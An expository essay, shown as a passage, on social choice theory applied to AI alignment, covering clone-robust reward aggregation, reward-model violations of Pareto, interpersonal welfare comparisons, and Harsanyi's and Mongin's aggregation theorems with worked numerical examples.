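The Borda count ranks C first, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects A. The ranked-pairs method, which breaks a cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority, elects B. Conitzer and colleagues proposed adding an explicit step to training, in which a jury ranks the responses and a voting rule combines the rankings before the reward model is trained on them. The developer has to choose the rule, and the proposal doesn't settle which one is best.

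### Near-duplicate answers

A language model often words the same answer in many ways, and the Borda count depends on how many of those versions are on the list. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three types of annotator and three responses. The table shows how often each response beats the others, counting a response as beating itself half the time.

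| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Total with a second copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

At first a has the highest total. Adding an exact copy of c raises b's total by 0.64 and a's by only 0.45, because b does better against c, so b takes the lead. This happens even though nobody's preferences have changed and the copy is not in contention for the highest total.

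A planner that writes its own list of options could exploit this. In the region, splitting the rail line into two routes that residents like equally breaks the three-way tie in the schools' favor, with 5 points for the schools, 4.5 for each route and 4 for the hospital. Splitting the schools would make the hospital win, and splitting the hospital would make the rail line win. The planner can therefore make any project win by duplicating the project it would beat head-to-head.

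Procaccia and colleagues also tried a more realistic case. They used a language model to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions scored romance highest, but when the training data also included near-copies of some descriptions, art scored highest. The researchers acknowledge that simulated annotators and a single prompt can't show how often this happens in practice.

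### Repairs and their guarantees

Their remedy is to weight each response by how distinctive it is. The method places all possible responses in a space where similar ones lie close together, and weights each sampled response by the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other sample. A response and its near-copy then split roughly the weight that either would have had alone. In the example, if c and its copy share c's weight, a leads again by the original margin. In the Paris test, the weighted rewards hardly changed. Procaccia and colleagues proved that adding a close enough copy changes every reward by an arbitrarily small amount, provided annotators' preferences vary smoothly across the space.

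The guarantee depends on how someone decides which responses are close. "Build the hospital" and "don't build the hospital" share most of their words, but a space that placed them close together would violate the assumption that preferences are smooth. The weights also don't restore Arrow's independence, since the ranking of two responses still depends on the other responses.

Reward models can also violate weak Pareto. The proof that rewards follow Borda scores assumed that each response's reward could be set independently, but a real reward model calculates rewards from features of the text, so changing one reward changes others. Luise Ge and colleagues found in 2024 that such a model can give a lower reward to a response that everybody prefers. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that limits on the reward model's weights can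 cause this even with one person. In a version of their example with numbers filled in, the person cares half as much about a response's first feature as about its second.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Value to the person | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | about 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | about −0.09 |

The reward model can put only a limited total weight on the two features. It puts nearly all of it on the first, which separates a clearly from the others, and so gets the small difference between b and c backward. Disagreement among people can limit the weights in much the same way. More flexible reward models, including small neural networks, can fail too. Hollender and Kraiczy propose choosing the training comparisons more evenly. They proved that simple linear reward models respect unanimity if the comparisons cover every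 direction in the feature space equally and all have the same size. No real collection of text is so regular, and even if one were, the rewards could still contradict a consistent set of majorities.

Other researchers propose training without rewards. *A Minimaximalist Approach* and *Jackpot!* train a model toward a maximal lottery, a random mixture of responses that wins at least half the time against any other mixture. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it, so the five people get blue. In the region's cycle, the lottery gives each project a one-third chance. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect the lottery, though adding near-copies can.

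*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* credits Paul Gölz and colleagues with a welfare guarantee for the lottery. The guarantee puts everyone's welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, and η measures how sharply annotators' choices respond to differences on that scale. When η is large, the best possible welfare is at most about η/2 times what the lottery achieves, and no method that takes one comparison from each annotator can guarantee a better ratio. For standard reward training, the worst-case ratio is at least about η. The lottery's guarantee is still weak for a planner, because at η = 20 it ensures only about a tenth of the best possible welfare.

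No method can do much better with this information, because very different populations can produce the same overall results. Suppose everyone picks b over a two times in three, so that a wins a third of the comparisons. The result is the same if half the people almost always pick b, because a would ruin them, and the rest pick a two times in three. Procaccia and colleagues proved that, because of this ambiguity, no training method can reliably recover people's average reward, even with unlimited data.

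Asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one would show which choices go together in the same person. Under fairly mild assumptions, that is enough to work out the population's mix of preferences. But the Bradley-Terry formula estimates how much people care from how consistently they choose, so someone who answers carelessly will seem to care little. A planner that added up the results would still need a reason to count one person's unit of reward as equal to another's.

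## Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Until the 1930s most welfare economists were utilitarians, who routinely weighed one person's gains against another's losses. The British economist Lionel Robbins then persuaded much of the profession that such comparisons had no scientific basis. Sen quotes Robbins's 1938 remark that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", but Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, quote almost the same words from the economist William Stanley Jevons in 1871. Jevons argued that if one mind were a thousand times as sensitive as another to everything, nobody could ever find out, because people's choices depend only on how their own motives compare with one another.

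Arrow made a stronger claim in 1951, that comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning". Pearce links views of this kind to logical positivism, a philosophy of the 1920s on which a statement is meaningful only if observation could verify it. Robbins denied that comparisons were scientific, but he thought people could still make them as value judgments. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod that was reprinted decades later, Robbins (1997) called the practical implications of their disagreement very slender. If Robbins was right, a planner may use comparisons as long as somebody takes responsibility for the value judgments, but if Arrow was right, the comparisons would be meaningless even then.

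Arrow's version is hard to believe. Sen gives the example of the emperor Nero, whose pleasure at the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of all the other Romans. Sen also cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that we could understand other people's feelings without comparing them with our own. Jevons's argument shows that choices alone can't settle how two people's feelings compare, but it leaves open whether other evidence could.

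### Rules that survive a change of scale

In 1970 Sen built a framework that lets a planner compare people's welfare and shows which comparisons each rule needs. A social welfare functional takes a profile of welfare numbers instead of rankings and returns a social ranking. Arrow's conditions carry over, except that independence now requires the planner to rank x against y the same way in any two profiles if no one's welfare number for x or for y differs between them. The planner must still judge each pair in isolation, but it can now use more than ordinal information.

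Some of what the welfare numbers show may depend only on the choice of scale, just as the same height is 180 in centimeters and 71 in inches. The framework therefore specifies which rescalings leave the real information unchanged, and requires the social ranking to stay the same after any of them. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers describe such a requirement as a filter on information. The less the planner can compare, the more rescalings it must allow for, and the fewer rules meet the requirement.

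Suppose Ann has welfare 9 under x and 4 under y, while Bob has 2 under x and 5 under y. The sum is higher under x, but the worst-off rule, which compares the lowest numbers, ranks y higher. The table shows the effect of changing Bob's scale.

| Bob's numbers | Sum under x and y | Lowest number under x and y |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2 and 5) | 11 and 9, so x | 2 and 4, so y |
| Tripled (6 and 15) | 15 and 19, so y | 6 and 4, so x |
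| Plus 10 (12 and 15) | 21 and 19, so x | 9 and 4, so x |

If nothing connects Bob's scale with Ann's, all three rows describe the same facts. Tripling Bob's numbers is a smaller case of the difference in sensitivity that Jevons described, and it reverses the choice under both rules. Adding 10 to Bob's numbers reverses the choice only under the worst-off rule. A planner that can't compare Ann with Bob can't use either rule, because its decision would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

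### Cardinal utility without comparisons

It might seem enough to measure each person's welfare on a cardinal scale, which records the relative sizes of the gaps between options. Sen proved in 1970 that this doesn't help:

> Suppose there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people. Suppose also that the social ranking must stay the same when each person's welfare numbers *W* are replaced by *aW* + *b*, where *a* is positive and both *a* and *b* can differ from person to person. Then no social welfare functional satisfies all of universal domain, ordering, weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship.

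Under independence, the planner can use only two numbers per person when it compares x with y. Suppose Ann's numbers are 9 and 4. Squaring them gives 81 and 16, and so does multiplying them by 13 and subtracting 36. The second change is a permitted rescaling of a cardinal scale, so it must leave the planner's ranking of x and y the same. Squaring produces the same numbers, so it must leave the ranking the same too. The two changes would give different results for a third option, z. If Ann has 6 under z, squaring gives 36 but the other formula gives 42. However, the planner may not consider z when it compares x with y.

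*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a general formula for *a* and *b*, which shows that the same method works for any change that keeps a person's two numbers in the same order. The planner can therefore use only each person's ranking of each pair, and Arrow's theorem applies. Sen wrote that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons", meaning that cardinal welfare numbers do not seem to avoid Arrow's result by themselves.

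If the planner relaxes independence a little, cardinal numbers become useful. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule, based on John Nash's theory of bargaining, that multiplies together people's gains over a fixed benchmark outcome. If Ann and Bob would both have 0 under the benchmark, x scores 9 × 2 = 18 and y scores 4 × 5 = 20, so y wins. Tripling Bob's numbers gives 54 and 60, and y still wins. Adding 10 to Bob's numbers raises his benchmark by 10 too, so his gains don't change. But the result depends on the benchmark. If it gave Ann 3 and Bob 1, the products would be 6 and 4, and x would win.

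Most social choice theorists no longer think that escaping Arrow's result strictly requires interpersonal comparisons, since relaxing independence also avoids it. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, accepts this but argues that relaxing independence amounts to allowing some comparisons indirectly. That seems right about the Nash rule, which counts a doubling of Ann's gain exactly as much as a doubling of Bob's. This is a comparison between them even though nobody has put their welfare on a common scale.

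### The information ladder

A planner that keeps independence needs comparisons of some kind. Each kind shrinks the set of permitted rescalings and lets in more rules.

| What the planner can compare between people | Permitted rescalings | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any increasing change, separate for each person | Dictatorship |
| Levels | Any increasing change, the same for everyone | Maximin, leximin |
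| Gains and losses | *aW* + *b*, with the same *a* for everyone | Utilitarian sum |
| Levels, gains and losses | *aW* + *b*, with the same *a* and *b* for everyone | All of the last three |
| All of these, plus a meaningful zero | *aW*, with the same *a* for everyone | Prioritarian rules too |

Comparing people's welfare levels and comparing their gains and losses are two of the weaker kinds of welfare comparison, and neither implies the other. A planner could know that Bob is worse off than Ann without knowing whether he would gain more than she would lose, or know the sizes of their gains and losses without knowing who is worse off.

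The theorems about these rules all keep universal domain, ordering and independence. They add Pareto indifference, which requires the planner to tie any two options that give everyone the same welfare, even if only one of them involves censorship. Blackorby and Bossert explain that, with at least three options, these conditions make the ranking depend only on people's welfare numbers. The theorems also assume anonymity, which is stronger than non-dictatorship and means that it makes no difference if two people swap their numbers.

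### Comparing levels

Level comparisons let the planner say that Bob is worse off under x than Ann is under y, but not by how much. Only the order of the four numbers, 2, 4, 5 and 9, matters. Replacing the 9 with a 6 keeps that order but lowers the sum under x from 11 to 8, so y now has the higher sum. The worst-off rule, usually called maximin, still picks y. The philosopher John Rawls made a version of this rule famous, although he applied it to resources such as income and rights rather than to welfare.

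A rule that uses only level comparisons and satisfies anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity (small changes in welfare never make the ranking jump) must rank outcomes by the welfare of whoever holds one fixed position in society. Maximin uses the worst off, but the position could also be the best off or the third from the bottom. The planner can't balance positions against each other because it can't tell a large sacrifice from a small one. Suppose moving from x to y takes Ann from 100 to 98 and Bob from 0 to 99 in one case, and Ann from 100 to 1 and Bob from 0 to 2 in another. The four numbers come in the same order in both cases, so the planner has to make the same choice in both.

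Maximin also ignores everyone who isn't worst off. If Bob had 2 under both options, maximin would rank them equally, though Ann has 9 under x and only 4 under y. This violates strong Pareto, the condition that an option is better if somebody gains and nobody loses. Leximin avoids this problem by comparing the second worst off when the worst off tie, then the third, and so on, but it isn't continuous. With Bob at 2 under both options, leximin ranks x above y. If his number under y rises to 2.001, it ranks y above x, however much better off Ann is under x. A tiny error in measuring Bob's welfare can therefore reverse the ranking.

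With three or more people, leximin is the only rule based on level comparisons that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and two further conditions:

- **Minimal equity.** When two people disagree and the same one is better off under both options, that person doesn't always strictly win.
- **Separability.** People whose welfare is the same under both options don't affect the ranking.

A planner limited to level comparisons cannot satisfy minimal equity in a moderate way, even though minimal equity seems much weaker than a rule that always puts the worst off first. Hammond (1979) proved a related result in *Equity in Two Person Situations*. If a planner with level comparisons, universal domain and independence is equitable in every dispute where only two people have a stake, it must be equitable in the same sense in every other dispute.

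Adding a third person, Carol, shows how demanding this can be. Suppose the planner always sides with the worse-off person in a two-person dispute.

| State | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Moving from state 1 to state 2 affects only Ann and Bob. Bob is worse off than Ann in both states and gains from the move, so state 2 is better. Moving from state 2 to state 3 affects only Bob and Carol, and state 3 is better for the same reason. The planner must therefore prefer state 3 to state 1, although Bob gains 1 and Ann and Carol lose 5 each. If Bob gains less at each step, the same argument applies to a million people, who all give up most of their welfare so that Bob can gain slightly.

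### Comparing gains and losses

If the planner can compare gains and losses but not levels, adding 10 to Bob's numbers is still a permitted rescaling, but tripling them isn't unless Ann's are tripled too. The sum survives and maximin doesn't. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that the utilitarian sum is then the only rule that satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto. The argument for two people is short enough to give in full:

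1. Compare x, where Ann has 9 and Bob has 2, with an imaginary option in which Ann has 5 and Bob has 6. Both sums are 11.
2. Subtract 5 from Ann's numbers and 2 from Bob's, which is a permitted rescaling. Under x they now have 4 and 0, and under the imaginary option 0 and 4.
3. By anonymity these are equally good, so x ties with the imaginary option.
4. Both Ann and Bob are better off under the imaginary option than under y, where they have 4 and 5. By the Pareto principle it is better than y, and so x is better than y.

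Without anonymity, and with continuity added, the planner could give people different weights, but it would still have to add up their welfare.

The utilitarian sum also satisfies minimal equity and separability. Utilitarianism and leximin therefore meet the same four ethical conditions, and which one the planner ends up with depends on which comparisons it can make. A planner shouldn't treat this result as a moral argument, because being unable to measure how much Ann loses is no reason to think that her loss doesn't matter.

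Being able to measure welfare is not a reason to maximize only its total. Sen points out that a utilitarian planner would give less income to someone who gets less enjoyment from it, perhaps because of a disability. The planner sends each dollar where it produces the most welfare, regardless of who is already worse off.

A rough exchange rate between Ann's points and Bob's can be enough for the planner to choose. The sum favors x if one of Bob's points is worth less than five thirds of one of Ann's. If the planner is confident that the rate lies between a half and one and a half, it can choose x. If it knows only that the rate lies between one and three, it can't rank the pair. Sen calls this partial comparability, and it explains why we can condemn Nero for burning Rome without measuring exactly how his gain compares with the Romans' losses. Harsanyi's theorem bears on the harder question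 of where such a rate could come from.

### Comparing levels, gains and losses

In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved that reasonable-looking axioms rule out a compromise between the total and the worst off, even for a planner that can make both kinds of comparison. With three or more people and full comparisons, any rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, minimal equity and separability is either leximin or utilitarian, though the utilitarian type need not treat options with equal sums as equally good. Eric Maskin showed the same year that replacing minimal equity with continuity excludes leximin and leaves exactly the utilitarian sum.

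Separability does the most to rule out the compromises. Hall and colleagues explain that without it, the planner can combine average welfare with a measure of inequality. For example, it could score each option by a weighted mix of the average and the lowest number. For Ann and Bob, x has an average of 5.5 and a lowest number of 2, while y has an average of 4.5 and a lowest number of 4. So x wins if the lowest number gets less than a third of the weight, and y wins if it gets more.

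Suppose the weights are equal, and Carol has the same welfare under x as under y.

| Carol's welfare | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.50 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 1.83 | 1.50 |

Carol's welfare is the same under either option, but it changes which one is chosen. When she has 10, Bob is the worst off under x, so the choice depends on his welfare and x loses. When she has 0, she is the worst off under both options, so the choice depends on the average and x wins.

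Separability forbids the planner's ranking of two options from depending on the welfare of people who are equally well off under both. This is practical, because the planner can settle a matter between Ann and Bob without finding out how everyone else is doing. With only two people, the condition adds nothing to strong Pareto, so the theorem needs at least three. But someone who cares about inequality for its own sake will reject separability, because how far Bob lags behind the rest of society depends on how well off the others are. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence against compromise than it looks.

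### A meaningful zero

Prioritarians offer a compromise that respects separability. They also add up welfare, but first transform it so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. One way is to add up *W* to the power *r*, where *r* lies between 0 and 1. With *r* = ½, the planner adds square roots, and x scores 4.41 to y's 4.24. Doubling everyone's numbers multiplies both totals by the same amount, so x still scores higher. But subtracting 2 from everyone's numbers leaves 7 and 0 under x, and 2 and 3 under y, so y scores higher, by 3.15 to 2.65. That subtraction doesn't change how the sum or the worst-off rule ranks x and y. The square-root rule needs a meaningful zero point, such as being dead on the QALY scale.

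Blackorby and Bossert consider three or more people whose welfare can be fully compared and has a fixed zero. They show that the rules satisfying anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and separability are those that add up welfare raised to a power *r*, with a separate weight for negative welfare. These axioms don't require priority for the worse off, because *r* can be above 1, which favors people who are already doing well.

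Their formula also has the awkward consequence that, among people below zero, the most miserable person gets the lowest priority. With *r* = ½, raising someone from −1 to 0 counts nearly six times as much as raising someone from −9 to −8. To put the worse off first at every level of welfare, a planner could instead use an exponential formula, such as the sum of −*e*^(−*W*/10) over everyone. This formula doesn't require a zero point, but it does require a unit of fixed size, because it ranks x above y in the original example and y above x if everyone's numbers double.

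A zero point can be enough to escape Arrow's theorem, even without the other comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a head-count rule that prefers whichever option leaves fewer people below zero and lets one fixed person break ties. If the planner sets zero at what was previously 3, Bob falls below zero under x and nobody does under y, so the rule prefers y. The rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, but it doesn't distinguish between people just below zero and people far below it.

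### What the numbers stand for

Hall and colleagues offer these results to engineers who automate the allocation of electricity, water or road space. In one example, a power grid can't take all the power its customers' solar panels produce, so the operator has to cut some of them back. If the operator knows what each lost unit costs each customer, it can minimize the total cost. If it can tell only who suffers more, it can protect whoever suffers most. If it can't compare customers at all, it can use the Nash rule, with a complete cutoff as the benchmark. Hall and colleagues advise designers to decide how far people's costs are comparable before choosing a formula, and to report that decision as part of the design.

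That is good advice, but it is easier to follow for solar panels than for a whole society. Lost electricity has a price, so it is clear what comparing two customers' losses would mean. For welfare in general, the framework of social welfare functionals assumes comparisons and classifies them by the rescalings they allow, but it doesn't include an account of what would make it true that Bob's 2 is lower than Ann's 4.

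How to compare people's welfare depends on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, the planner faces Jevons's problem again. If it is getting what one wants, the planner could give everyone 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. These numbers would be observable, but when both get what they want, someone content with cheap food would count as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar. Sen adds that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to want less. He would rather compare what people are able to do and be. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, study measures that assign a comparable number to a person's circumstances and preferences together. These measures make comparisons possible, but somebody has to choose which one to use.

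That choice can matter more than the choice between leximin and utilitarianism. Suppose Bob's 2 and 5 measure his living conditions, but he stopped hoping for much long ago and rates his satisfaction 8 under x and 9 under y. If we use his satisfaction ratings and Ann's numbers stay the same, the sum and the worst-off rule now both favor x, even though Bob's living conditions are still worse under x. These theorems take the numbers as given, so none of them could reveal a mistake.

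## Harsanyi's theorem and the choice of a common unit

A planner that adds up people's welfare needs a reason to add and a way to convert one person's units of welfare into another's. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi looked for the reason in people's attitudes to risk. He considered how people and planners rank lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities.

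Lotteries can measure the gaps between a person's options. Suppose Ann ranks the hospital first, the schools second and the rail line third, and we assign 1 to the hospital and 0 to the rail line. If she is indifferent between the schools for certain and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of the hospital and a 40 percent chance of the rail line, the schools get 0.6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose ranking of lotteries meets a few consistency conditions ranks them by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of such numbers. Ann's numbers are cardinal and come from her preferences alone.

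Suppose that every person and the planner rank lotteries by expected utility, and that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is. Then the planner's utility for any option *x* is *W*(*x*) = β₁*U*₁(*x*) + … + βₙ*U*ₙ(*x*) + γ, where the βs and γ are fixed numbers.

If the planner also sides with anyone whose preference nobody opposes (strong Pareto), all the weights β are positive.

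### The proof, and what it leaves out

The argument for two people uses three reference options. Option o gives Ann and Bob each utility 0, and we can set the planner's utility for it to 0 too. Option a gives Ann 1 and Bob 0, and option b gives Ann 0 and Bob 1. We call the planner's utilities for these two options α and β. We then consider any other option x, which gives Ann, say, 4 and Bob 6.

1. A lottery with a 10 percent chance of x, and o otherwise, gives Ann an expected utility of 0.4 and Bob 0.6.
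2. A lottery with a 40 percent chance of a and a 60 percent chance of b gives them the same, 0.4 and 0.6.
3. Both people are indifferent between the two lotteries, so the planner is too.
4. The planner also ranks lotteries by expected utility, so 0.1 × *W*(x) = 0.4α + 0.6β. Therefore *W*(x) = 4α + 6β.

The weights are the planner's utilities for a and b. Ann prefers a to b and Bob prefers b to a, so the unanimity condition doesn't constrain how the planner compares the two. Any two positive weights satisfy the theorem, including a million for Ann and one for Bob.

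The weights also depend on arbitrary choices of scale. If we double all of Ann's numbers, we have to halve her weight to keep the planner's ranking the same. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) describes Sen's objection that weights which change with the utilities don't amount to a utilitarian rule. The paper reformulates the theorem so that the utility numbers can vary, which makes it possible to add anonymity and derive equal weights. It also shows that, in this setting, requiring the planner to satisfy the main condition of expected utility is equivalent to letting it compare people's gains and losses, but not their levels of utility. That explains why Harsanyi's premises lead to the sum, since the sum was also the rule that survived when a planner could compare only gains and losses. But equal weights on Ann's and Bob's numbers are fair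 only if somebody has already chosen the right scales for them.

Harsanyi took a moral judgment to be the preference of someone with an equal chance of being anybody in the population. He thought such an observer would maximize average utility, which gives everyone equal weight. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his claim that this follows "without any additional ethical postulates". But the observer must decide whether it is better to be Ann with the hospital or Bob with the schools, which already requires comparing their utilities.

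The theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's because, like the Bergson-Samuelson function, it concerns a single profile. It allows the weights to change in any way when somebody's preferences change. A planner that used a fixed method to find the weights in every profile, without comparing people, would have to give up independence because of Sen's result about cardinal utility.

### Whether these utilities measure welfare

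Suppose we know that Bob's welfare is 0, 36 or 100 under three outcomes. Bob is cautious about risk, and he is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best outcome and a 40 percent chance of the worst. His utilities in Harsanyi's sense could then be 0, 6 and 10, the square roots of his welfare. If everyone is like Bob, a planner that adds up utilities is adding square roots of welfare, which makes it prioritarian even though it meets all of Harsanyi's conditions.

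Sen and the economist John Weymark pressed this objection. They accepted that the planner's utility would be a sum of people's utilities, but denied that Harsanyi had shown it to be a sum of their welfare. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls this the standard objection. Harsanyi could not see its point, and replied that if a planner uses certain numbers to represent everyone's interests, refusing to call them welfare is a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

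Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" probably didn't refer to any one way of measuring the gaps between outcomes, so utilitarians who talked of adding up well-being hadn't settled exactly what to add. Harsanyi proposed a way to settle this and then proved a theorem about the result. On this view, Bob's utility of 6 doesn't misrepresent his 36, because the 36 isn't a separate fact about him.

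Greaves may be right about what the word meant, but a planner can still have to choose between two scales. Suppose it maximizes the expected total of a detailed health measure that gives Bob's outcomes 0, 36 and 100. It would choose an even chance of Bob's best or worst outcome over the middle one for certain, because the gamble's expected score is 50, which is more than 36. Bob prefers the certain outcome, which is worth 6 on Harsanyi's scale, compared with 5 for the gamble. The planner would be overruling Bob about a risk that only he bears, and anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to use Harsanyi's numbers.

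### Fairness and equality

People can dispute Harsanyi's other premises even if they all agree on the scales. In each of the following plans, a coin toss may affect whether Ann and Bob get a treatment, which is worth 1 to each of them.

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| Toss for it | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| Both or neither | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |

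A planner that weights Ann and Bob equally expects a total of 1 from each plan, so it has no preference among them. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin for the treatment is better than giving it to Ann, because the toss gives Bob a fair chance. A planner that maximizes expected utility can't prefer the toss, because if it values Ann's getting the treatment and Bob's getting it equally, it must place the same value on an even chance of each.

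Harsanyi was not persuaded, and the title of his 1975 reply to Sen asked whether welfare economists had "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". One way to defend his premise is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Bob loses a fair draw" is a different social state from "nobody considered Bob", and a planner may rank them differently without breaking the rules of expected utility. But this helps only if the fair draw raises somebody's utility. If neither Bob nor anyone else cares how he came to miss the treatment, the fairness of the draw adds nothing to the utilities the planner counts.

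The bottom row raises a problem for the unanimity premise. Ann and Bob each have a 50 percent chance of the treatment whether they toss for it or share the same fate, so both are indifferent, and Harsanyi's planner must be too. An egalitarian might well prefer the shared fate, because the toss is certain to leave one person worse off than the other. As Greaves observes, anyone who values equality of welfare for its own sake has a principled reason to reject unanimity over lotteries.

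### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Harsanyi's lotteries have probabilities that everybody accepts, but people often disagree about what a real policy will do, even when they want the same results. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of a duel between two men. Each man values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and losing at −5, so he wants to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. If each puts his own chance at 85 percent, each expects to gain 0.10, and they agree to fight.

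The two men's utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. Even a planner that adopted one man's beliefs would expect him to gain 0.10 and his opponent to lose 4.10, so it would endorse the duel only if it weighted his utility more than 41 times as heavily as his opponent's.

This near-dictatorship is typical. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (1979), Hylland and Zeckhauser assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. They proved that if the group must also respect unanimity, its beliefs must be those of one member. Philippe Mongin proved a related result in 1995 for people and planners who maximize expected utility using their own probabilities. If people's beliefs differ, then under some technical conditions a planner who satisfies weak Pareto must share one person's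 beliefs or utilities, and no planner can satisfy strong Pareto.

A simple version of the argument needs only two policies. Ann thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a new industry will come to the region, and Bob thinks the chance is 30 percent.

1. One policy affects only Ann. She gains 1 if the industry comes and loses 2 if it doesn't, so she expects to gain 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Nobody objects, so by strong Pareto the planner must favor it. It can do so only if it puts the chance of the industry above two thirds.
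2. The other policy affects only Bob. He gains 1 if the industry stays away and loses 2 if it comes, so he also expects to gain 0.1. The planner can favor this policy only if it puts the chance of the industry below one third.
3. No probability is both above two thirds and below one third. The planner can avoid the contradiction only by giving Ann or Bob no weight.

If the planner adopts both policies, Ann and Bob each still expect to gain 0.1, so everybody wants the package. But whether or not the industry comes, one of them will gain 1 and the other will lose 2, so the planner can be sure that the total will be −1.

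Vaguer beliefs help only in some cases. Suppose each person regards a range of probabilities as plausible and favors a policy only if it does better across the whole range. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that the planner can then give everyone some weight, provided the ranges overlap. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2025) shows that if people find some probabilities within their range more plausible than others, the planner must ignore somebody unless there is a probability that everyone considers among the most plausible. For example, if Ann's single best guess is 50 percent and Bob's is 51, the planner must ignore somebody even if their ranges overlap.

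Making a planner respect people's hesitations can worsen its judgments. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes a reform that gives one politician 30 and the other −70, with the winner depending on which of two events occurs. Both politicians put the probability of each event between 20 and 80 percent, so neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform. A planner that has to respect this shared hesitation can't say so either, although the reform yields a total of −40 whatever happens. The politicians have the same beliefs, but one hesitates because the probability of the first event could be as high as 80 percent, and the other because it could be as low as 20 percent.

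### When unanimity should count

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-modernizing neighbor. Some want it because they expect an influx of goods and people to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin argues that an international organization shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge. A planner needs reasons for its preference, and here the people's reasons conflict.

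Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the planner to respect unanimity only over options whose outcomes have probabilities that everybody accepts. This weaker condition still yields a weighted sum of utilities, and it also makes the planner's beliefs a weighted average of everyone's. In the duel, equal weights give each man a 50 percent chance of winning and an expected utility of −2, so the planner opposes it. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) make a related proposal to accept a unanimous preference only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone, because beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. The duel fails this test because no belief gives both men more than a five-in-six chance of winning.

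Even agreement about probabilities can mislead, as another of Mongin's examples shows. Two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains a few white balls and many black ones, look at it privately and put it back. A planner asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a black ball thinks that probably neither drew white, and answers "even". Someone who drew a white ball thinks it is probably the only one, and answers "odd". If both answer "odd", the planner can work out that both drew white, so the number is two, and it should reject the answer they agree on. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a similar objection to Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition, which can force a planner to contradict what everybody would prefer if they pooled their information.

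A better approach is to take only the utilities from the population and get the probabilities from the best available evidence. How likely the industry is to come is a factual question, and there is no reason to answer it with a formula for combining people's interests. The drawback is that the planner will sometimes refuse what everyone has asked for because it trusts its own probabilities over theirs.

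### A shared unit

None of this supplies the missing weights. In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that there seemed to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to compare their units of utility. Caradonna and Raines propose one in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026). Their unit is a change that can be made to any option, such as giving everybody one more loaf of bread.

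Write φₜ(*x*) for option *x* with *t* units of some good added. The good can be abstract, provided that adding none of it changes nothing and that adding *s* units and then *t* units is the same as adding *s* + *t*. It is a unit for a person's utility *U* if

*U*(φₜ(*x*)) = *U*(*x*) + *t*

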